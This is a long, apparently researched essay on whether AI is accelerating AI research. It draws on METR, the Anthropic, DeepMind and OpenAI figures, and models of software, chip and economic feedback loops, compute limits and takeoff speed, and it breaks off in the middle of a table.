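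The distinction affects a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling has to be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The case that it has is much weaker if "other inputs" includes compute that AI made worth buying.

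In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite. Brinsa says METR used figures in it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

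### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind gave almost the opposite account of its own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October the company saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

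In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, explains that this meant AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. Ideas get harder to find, so even steady progress requires more research effort every year. AI could be supplying much of the extra effort without making the index rise any faster. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is an executive's impression, while the October report at least refers to a measured trend. DeepMind's experience is therefore some evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the company's rate of progress.

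OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives a narrower measure, the share of research tasks that the company's agents complete without help. It estimates that in October they completed 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

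The doubling since March is impressive, but people chose which tasks to hand over. Success rates could rise because researchers learned what the agents are good at, or lag behind the agents' progress because researchers started giving them harder work. The rates also don't show whether OpenAI's models are improving faster. If a project is held up by serving code, an agent that monitors training runs perfectly won't finish it much sooner.

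OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure. Over a year, that would be comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. Some of the gain in AI labour comes from better models, but some comes from running more of them, which takes inference compute. The 44% that Tadepalli leaves to AI therefore includes a contribution from computing power.

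### How much faster are the researchers?

If overall progress has doubled, the uplift to researchers, meaning the factor by which AI raises their productivity, must be larger. Cotra estimates how much larger. METR says the growth of training compute hasn't accelerated, so better software has to account for the whole increase. If it used to provide two thirds of progress, its pace must rise 2.5-fold:

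$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$$

If software research provided half of the progress, its pace must triple to account for the acceleration. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, the labour required grows with the square of the speed-up, so making software research 2 to 3 times faster through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

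Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of today's uplift is therefore about tenfold. Anthropic's employees gave a similar average in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

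The tenfold estimate assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old path. If Anthropic increased its compute in proportion to uplift, as Tadepalli argues, no squaring is needed. An uplift of 2.5 to 3 would have been enough to double overall progress at the start, though somewhat more would be needed now because new ideas are harder to find. In that case, doubts about a tenfold uplift aren't a good reason to reject METR's apparent doubling.

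Survey results vary widely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded, and their speed by 3. Speed can rise more than value because people spend some of the time they save on less important work. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

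Anthropic's survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of about 4 times for the uplift from AI. In Redwood Research's article about it, Greenblatt explains that this figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considers an uplift that large very unlikely.

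People have also misjudged this before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential trial in which AI made experienced software developers less productive in early 2025. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

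Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that it still implies an uplift of more than 2 times if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding has a weight of one half in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. With a weight of one third, output doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

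### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress that has doubled in speed won't necessarily keep getting faster. That requires each improvement in AI to raise research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 how large this effect has to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

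$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, and $\varepsilon$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Tripling compute adds about $6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7.1$ points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds as many.

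For $r$, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. Once efficiency has tripled, then, research effort also has to triple to keep progress going at the same rate. If better AI is to provide all of that effort, productivity must triple over 7.1 points:

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\ln 3}{7.1} = \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

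Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported, each point added about 9%, because $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. On the same scale as the threshold, the gain is $\ln 4/16 \approx 0.087$ per point, so the feedback loop had about 56% of the strength it needed.

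The 9% is probably too high as an average for this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It is also an uplift to labour, which raises research output by less than fourfold when experimental compute stays the same. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift makes research only 2.1 times as fast, which is less than 5% per point. The two figures behind the 9% also don't quite match, since employees gave the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points lead to Opus 4.8.

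Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending, which is to multiply inference's share of research spending by the exchange rate between index points and inference compute (0.15 to 0.3 in logarithmic terms). AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. Even if all of that was inference and staff cost nothing, the gain per point would be only 2% to 4%. At an exchange rate of 0.3, inference would have to be about half of all research spending for the gain to reach the threshold. The estimate relies on old studies for the exchange rate and assumes that Anthropic had divided its spending well.

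But the recent gain could be much larger than the average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, because early models were of almost no use to researchers. For example, if uplift doubled from 2 to 4 over the last four points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The employees' later answer of 12 times could also change the result. Over 16 points, the threshold is an uplift of $e^{16/6.5}$, or about 11.7, so an uplift of 12 would just reach it if the internal model scored no higher than Opus 4.8. A newer model probably scores higher, which would raise the threshold. Emoji votes are also weak evidence for a conclusion this important.

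The threshold is no more secure than the 9%. It depends on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. With research inputs still growing threefold a year, those estimates imply:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
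| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and their conclusion reverses. Estimates that cover all stages of training seem more relevant, because the index measures finished models. But compute figures for models since 2024 are too uncertain to show which estimate is best.

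Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold up instead. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months. If coding inference had a weight of just 5% in research spending and grew at the same rate for a year, the return would fall to about 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21%. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they don't know the true weight and think it is still low.

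The 6.5 is also uncertain. If better algorithms raise capabilities only half as much as an equal increase in training compute, the threshold doubles to 31%. Such a difference is possible because there is evidence that some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much productivity researchers gain from a more capable model. Whenever a company finishes a new model, it could run such a trial by giving the model to some teams a few weeks before the others. Both groups would need the same compute for experiments, or the trial would again mix the effect of better AI with the effect of more chips. The company could then repeat the trial with extra compute for some of the teams with the new model, which would show how much of the benefit depends on running more experiments.

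## Can more capable AI obtain the chips, power and money it lacks?

Capable AI could help a developer get more compute by designing better chips, doing the physical work of making them, or earning the money to buy them. Each can become a feedback loop, because the extra compute helps produce better AI. All three are slower than the software loop, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model.

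### Better chips from the same factories

The chip-design loop starts when AI takes over the thinking that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment. The factories then have to adapt to the new technology, which Forethought expects to take months, and make a useful number of chips, which takes many more months. Only then can a developer train a better model on the new chips and use it to work on the next design.

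AI could greatly shorten the design stage. It would affect the later stages less, because chip researchers have to test many ideas in physical experiments, and a silicon wafer takes weeks to pass through a factory, whoever designed the chip. Forethought also expects AI to automate this work later than AI research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, so developers have little data to train their models on.

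A better chip design improves only the chips made after it is introduced. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and its factories add another 100 a year. A design that doubles the performance of each new chip raises next year's total from 200 to 300, a gain of 50%. The design also has to address the actual shortage. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins several chips into one unit. The processors themselves weren't scarce, so a design that needed less memory would probably have helped more than a faster processor.

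However, the returns to chip research look better than the returns to software research. According to Forethought, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment, but even if thinking accounted for only a third of them, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for software, the return to thinking alone would be about 1.7, well above 1. Forethought gives the chip research loop a 65% chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself, compared with 50% for software.

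### Machines that build machines

In the chip-production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. More factories make more chips, which developers use to train AI that designs better robots. Building a chip factory takes years, the longest delay in any of the loops. AI could shorten it with better planning and robots that work around the clock, but robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress. Forethought therefore expects people to keep doing this work after AI takes over the other two kinds of research.

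This loop is probably the strongest once it gets going. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as they can make everything they need. If they also improve robot designs even slightly, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could weaken the loop, but innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 80% for this loop alone and 90% for all three research and production loops together. In their review of growth under advanced AI, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production so that machines can replicate themselves would dramatically raise economic growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

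A strong feedback loop can still be slow at first. If robots and factories took two years to double in number by copying themselves, capacity would grow by 41% a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter already grows by about 150% a year, because the AI industry can draw on workers, machinery and power stations that the rest of the economy has already provided. Self-replicating factories would matter most once the industry couldn't take a much larger share of those resources.

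### Paying for more chips

The economic loop starts when better AI earns more from customers, or investors expect it to. The developer orders more chips, the manufacturers expand, and somebody builds a data centre and connects it to a power supply. The first step can be very quick, since investors may commit money before a model has earned anything, but the later ones are slow. A large data centre often takes more than a year to build, and a new power station usually takes longer. AI could speed up the engineering and paperwork, but people will still have to do the construction until robots improve.

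This loop also needs a different kind of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms against a benchmark, from the broad capabilities that make AI useful across the economy. An AI system that is superb at making training runs cheaper could earn almost nothing from customers, while one that is mediocre at research could pay for many chips by doing office work.

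A single company can add chips faster than the industry as a whole, because it can outbid others for the existing supply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both increased their compute faster than the world has, and expects the leading developers to hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. A developer that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled its own every year, while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, would have half of the total in less than four years. After that, however much it earned, its growth would depend mainly on how fast the world could make chips.

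### Weak loops that work together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several of these loops running at once. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if each would be too weak alone.

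A simple example, with invented numbers rather than figures from their paper, has two sectors, software and chip design. In each, doubling research labour raises performance by 0.6 doublings. AI does all the research, and AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. The table shows the effect of an initial doubling of AI labour over successive rounds of the loop.

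| Round | Extra doublings of AI labour if only software improves | If only chips improve | If both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| Total over all rounds | 1.5 | 1.5 | No limit |

Either sector alone fizzles out, but together they accelerate, because each gives the other more AI labour to work with. With $r_S$ as the return to software research, $r_H$ as the return to chip research and $f$ as the share of chip research that AI does, the condition in this example is

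$$r_S + f\, r_H > 1$$

This assumes that people and AI combine as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If the software and chip research returns are both 0.6, AI has to do more than two thirds of chip research for the total to exceed 1. But if $r_H$ is 5, the historical figure that Forethought cites, automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.25 to the total, and any software return above 0.75 is enough. The economic loop would add another 0.2 if each doubling of AI labour earned enough to buy 15% more chips, which is 0.2 doublings.

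Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is demanding, given how little anyone knows about automating long research projects.

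The delays also make the six-year figure doubtful. If a chip factory takes two or three years to build, six years allows only two or three generations of factories, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software and chip design. If software couldn't sustain it alone, progress might jump when AI took over the research, slow down, and speed up again once new chips arrived. Forethought considers a "bumpy" path like this fairly plausible, with the first burst fading after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute. It also finds a gradual version plausible, in which progress starts at about the 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only later.

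### A model without an explosion

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for a conference volume of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gets a very different result from assumptions that seem just as favourable to AI. In this model, AI can do every kind of economically valuable work, including science, if it has enough compute. The world's compute, $Q$, grows at a constant rate $g_Q$, which nothing in the model can change. Science gets a fixed share of the compute, and $\beta$ again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, technology, $Z$, and output, $Y$, grow at the rates

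$$g_Z = \frac{g_Q}{\beta} \qquad g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

Output grows faster than compute because science also makes the compute used in the rest of the economy more productive. But both grow at constant rates, so neither explodes. Restrepo concludes that an explosion would need "an exploding amount of compute".

Growth in this model could still be very fast. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. At that rate, and with an illustrative $\beta$ of 2, output would eventually grow by 47% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy now.

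The most important difference between the two models is what determines the growth of compute. In Restrepo's, a richer economy doesn't buy chips any faster, and scientific progress doesn't make them better or cheaper. Suppose instead that a fixed share of output, $s$, goes to buying more compute. Output is roughly proportional to $ZQ$, so, if we ignore chips that wear out,

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = sY \propto sZQ \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto sZ$$

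Better technology now makes compute grow faster, and more compute improves technology. The growth rate keeps rising for any finite value of $\beta$, so this one change is enough to produce an explosion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that standard models of growth through research usually become explosive once an economy can accumulate labour by reinvesting its output. AI makes this possible because output can be spent on chips that do the same work as people, whose number can't be increased this way.

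The models also treat software differently. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling, so there is no software loop in the long run. That assumption seems reasonable for the distant future, but it is little help in predicting the years before software approaches its limits.

AI companies use their income to buy chips, so Restrepo's assumption about compute isn't literally true. It could still be the better approximation over a few years if factories and power stations can't expand faster no matter how much buyers offer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly companies can turn money into working chips.

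### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The growth rate has fallen since 2023, whereas it should be rising if better AI were already accelerating chip production. However, 2023 was an unusual year because of the rush that followed ChatGPT.

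The supply of computing power can still jump when a manufacturer makes more chips and better ones at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The average chip was also about 20% more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

By January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They would draw over 10 gigawatts, before counting the other equipment in data centres. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. That is roughly 1% of the world's electricity. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and we assume, for illustration, that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI's power use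 will grow about 1.8-fold a year and reach a tenth of the world's present electricity supply in about four years.

### Borrowed money

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of their own earnings. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same pace.

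The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from external financing, mostly debt. That figure already looks low, because Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Five years at that rate would total about $5 trillion, and with 30% annual growth the total would be $9 trillion.

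In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest technology companies' AI-related bond issues would more than double, to over $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank said the AI boom was supporting global growth but making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

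According to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, the Bank of England considers AI financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque, so that trouble in one area is more likely to spread to another. (Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products.) Share prices had recently fallen sharply because of worries about AI companies' prospects, but still looked high on some measures. They depend heavily on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

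The economic loop can therefore run backwards. If profits disappoint, lenders charge more or withdraw, developers cancel data centres and buy fewer chips, and AI improves more slowly, which makes investors less willing to invest. This could happen while the technology is still advancing, if investors expected it to earn money sooner.

### When spending runs into the size of the economy

Even eager investors can't increase spending indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that, with capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year, speeding up chip production would require dramatic changes to the economy. As a rough estimate, if the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold and each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, spending has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so spending would pass a tenth of today's output in a little over four years and all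 of it in just over eight.

The growth of compute has to slow well before then, unless chips get cheaper much faster. If AI's share of the economy stopped rising, the economy grew by 3% a year, and a dollar bought 40% more compute each year, the amount of compute added annually would grow by about 44% a year. The loops through chip design and the wider economy matter because they could raise those two rates. If AI raised economic growth to 20% a year, the 44% would become 68%. If AI also doubled the yearly improvement in compute per dollar to 80%, the amount added annually would grow 2.2-fold each year, still slightly below today's rate.

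Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. For instance, a government could refuse permission for power lines or data centres that investors were willing to fund.

### How far away are the physical limits?

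Even if AI overcame all these economic obstacles, physics would still set a limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough estimates of how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow by.

For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with the human brain, which they estimate performs about $10^{24}$ calculations during a lifetime of learning. They assume that a future AI at the level of top human experts would need $10^{29}$ calculations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. AI could learn even more efficiently than the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to build the brain under biological constraints. They think that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.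 This is the least certain of their estimates, partly because it treats one calculation on a chip as equivalent to one in the brain.

The estimate for chip technology is firmer. Chips now perform about $10^{13}$ calculations per joule of energy, and an Epoch AI estimate leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement within the current approach. A physical law called Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows at most $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, then

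$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10 \times 10^{13}} = 3 \times 10^{6}$$

so chips could become about three million times as efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further still.

Energy is the limit on chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and suppose it could rise a hundredfold. That share has since risen to roughly 1%, so part of the increase has already happened. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, and capturing all of the sun's output from space could increase it another billionfold.

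| Source of effective compute | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 (range 9 to 17) |
| Chip technology | About 2 with the current approach, 6 at Landauer's limit |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production with all of the sun's energy | About 9 more |

From these figures, Forethought estimates that better software could yield about four capability jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far. Better chip technology would add about two more, and increased chip production another two to five.

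The speed of progress has a limit too. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about a hundred times the recent pace, at which effective training compute would double roughly every day instead of every three months. Thirteen orders of magnitude is 43 doublings, or about six weeks at that speed. The whole increase would take longer, because progress would first have to accelerate to that speed and would slow down again near the end.

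Even if the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year without accelerating, it will use up the 11 orders of magnitude of growth available from chip technology and Earth-based production in about 28 years.

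## What does this imply for how soon and how fast AI advances?

Forecasters treat timelines and takeoff speed as separate questions. Timelines concern when a given level of AI arrives, such as AI that can do all AI research. Takeoff speed is how quickly capability rises once AI does that research. A shortage of compute can change one without much affecting the other.

Suppose that automating all AI research takes a thousand times today's effective compute. If a developer's stock of chips and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches that level in a little over three years. If its stock of chips grows by only 50% a year instead, it takes about four and a half years. But the takeoff that follows may be just as fast, because on a fixed stock of chips its speed depends on how many chips the developer has, not how quickly it acquired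 them.

Poor substitution between research labour and experiments (a low σ) has the opposite effect. It matters little to the date of full automation as long as staff and chips grow roughly together, because neither becomes very scarce relative to the other. But it caps the speed-up once AI multiplies research labour by hundreds while the number of experiments stays the same. A low σ would still delay full automation somewhat, because AI already adds to research labour today.

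### Simulating a takeoff on fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start when a developer deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's compute never grows after that. Three numbers largely determine what happens next:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. The range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
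- The returns to software research, $r$, determine whether progress then accelerates. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of AI progress.

Each doubling of software takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before, where $p$ measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research and has a median of 0.3. With the median values, software at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. If $r$ stayed at 1.2, each doubling would be about 3% shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. But Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. It drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Progress is then only around 30% faster than just after the initial jump, and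 it slows from that point on.

They drew values at random from these ranges and counted how often a given amount of progress fitted into a short period.

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60% and 20% and warn against trusting the exact numbers. They also assume that software has provided half of recent progress, so they count three years of overall progress as six years of software progress.

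The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Getting three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently, and 60% of the draws for the initial speed-up are above six. Getting ten years in one requires a factor of twenty, and 17% of the draws are above that. These shares almost match the results in the table, so over a year, acceleration in some runs seems to offset slowdown in others. Getting ten years in four months requires a factor of sixty, nearly twice the largest initial speed-up allowed, so it happens only when progress accelerates a great deal afterwards.

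The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly researchers' guesses. Five researchers thought that AI of this kind would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Their average estimate was about 5, which implies that software progress would be 10 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

A second version of the simulation includes these weaker systems and has AI speed up research gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. This version starts earlier, so Davidson and Houlden give it a higher $r$ and more room for improvement.

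### How the simulations treat compute

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1 and give labour and experimental compute equal weights. Under these assumptions, the AI researchers speed up software progress about 15-fold, after allowing for duplicated work. At σ = 0.71, close to the estimates from factories, the same researchers would speed it up only 4.3-fold. Doubling their number would add very little, so $r$ would fall from 1.2 to about 0.24, and each doubling of software would take at least 14% longer than the last. Software progress would still jump at first, but hardly any takeoff would follow unless better software also reduced the compute needed for experiments.

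Compute also affects their estimate of $r$, which they reached in several steps:

| Step | $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design methods for | 1.7 |
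| Returns get worse before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The reduction for experimental compute is only a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. Dividing by three at that step would give a final $r$ of about 0.5, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller reduction by arguing that growing compute hasn't increased the number of frontier-scale experiments, so it can't explain much past progress. This argument is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with a σ of 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ close to zero when they treated frontier-scale experiments as the scarce input. If experiments have to be that large, $r$ needs less correction for past compute growth, but extra AI researchers may also achieve much less.

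### Waiting for each model to finish training

To benefit fully from many software improvements, a developer has to train a new model with them, which now takes about three months. As research speeds up, training has to get shorter or it will slow overall progress. But halving the length of a run on the same chips also halves its compute, so the developer needs twice the algorithmic efficiency to get an equally good model.

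Davidson and Houlden account for this in another version of their simulation. Software now has to double six times, rather than five, for the pace of progress to double, because the extra doubling goes toward shortening training. The results barely change. The chance of three years' progress in one year is still 57%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one is 19%.

This version assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that each cycle of the feedback loop probably has some minimum length. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such fast loops to run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. With such a minimum, progress would accelerate while the cycles got shorter, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once they reached it.

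A minimum training time would matter most for the extreme results. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress is a ten-billion-fold increase. If each training run takes three months, a developer could train four models in a year, and fitting ten years of progress into that year would require each model to have about 300 times the effective compute of the last. Fitting it into four months would leave time for only one run. Three years of progress in one year would require only about a sixfold gain from each of the four models.

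There may also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI argues that a model of self-improvement should include how quickly technology raises this limit, as well as the returns to research and the difficulty of finding ideas. But even steady exponential progress could be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs at a constant ten times its human-only speed, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

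### If chip growth slows first

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how quickly AI will learn to do longer tasks if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projected in 2025, at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They estimate that AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 without the slowdown.

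AI reaches the milestone of completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. At that level of reliability, AI can currently do only shorter tasks, so it needs more progress, and more of that progress falls in the period of slow growth.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, five doublings take 35 months. Under a formula that makes this growth rate proportional to that of compute, halving compute growth would stretch the five doublings to almost six years.

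Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. The length of task the models could complete rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

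The forecast assumes that better algorithms come only from experimental compute. Extra AI researchers would then contribute nothing, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge this and say that the forecast would no longer apply if such an explosion began.

They also sketch a version in which research labour matters. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weights, and the return to increasing both is 1. If compute growth halves but labour growth stays the same, task length grows at 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. If labour growth also triples because AI supplies more of the labour, task length grows slightly faster than it did before the slowdown. A chip slowdown would therefore delay automation much less if AI were already doing a lot of the research, provided labour and experiments substitute for each other well enough.

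### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe can speed up AI progress for months without starting a lasting takeoff. If training a model has two parts, the total compute needed is the sum of what each part needs, so overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Say both start at 2, so that $A$ is 1, and both have been doubling every year. Then AI learns to improve the first part and doubles its efficiency every month, while the second part continues as before.

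| Month | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Overall efficiency, $A$ | Growth over the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
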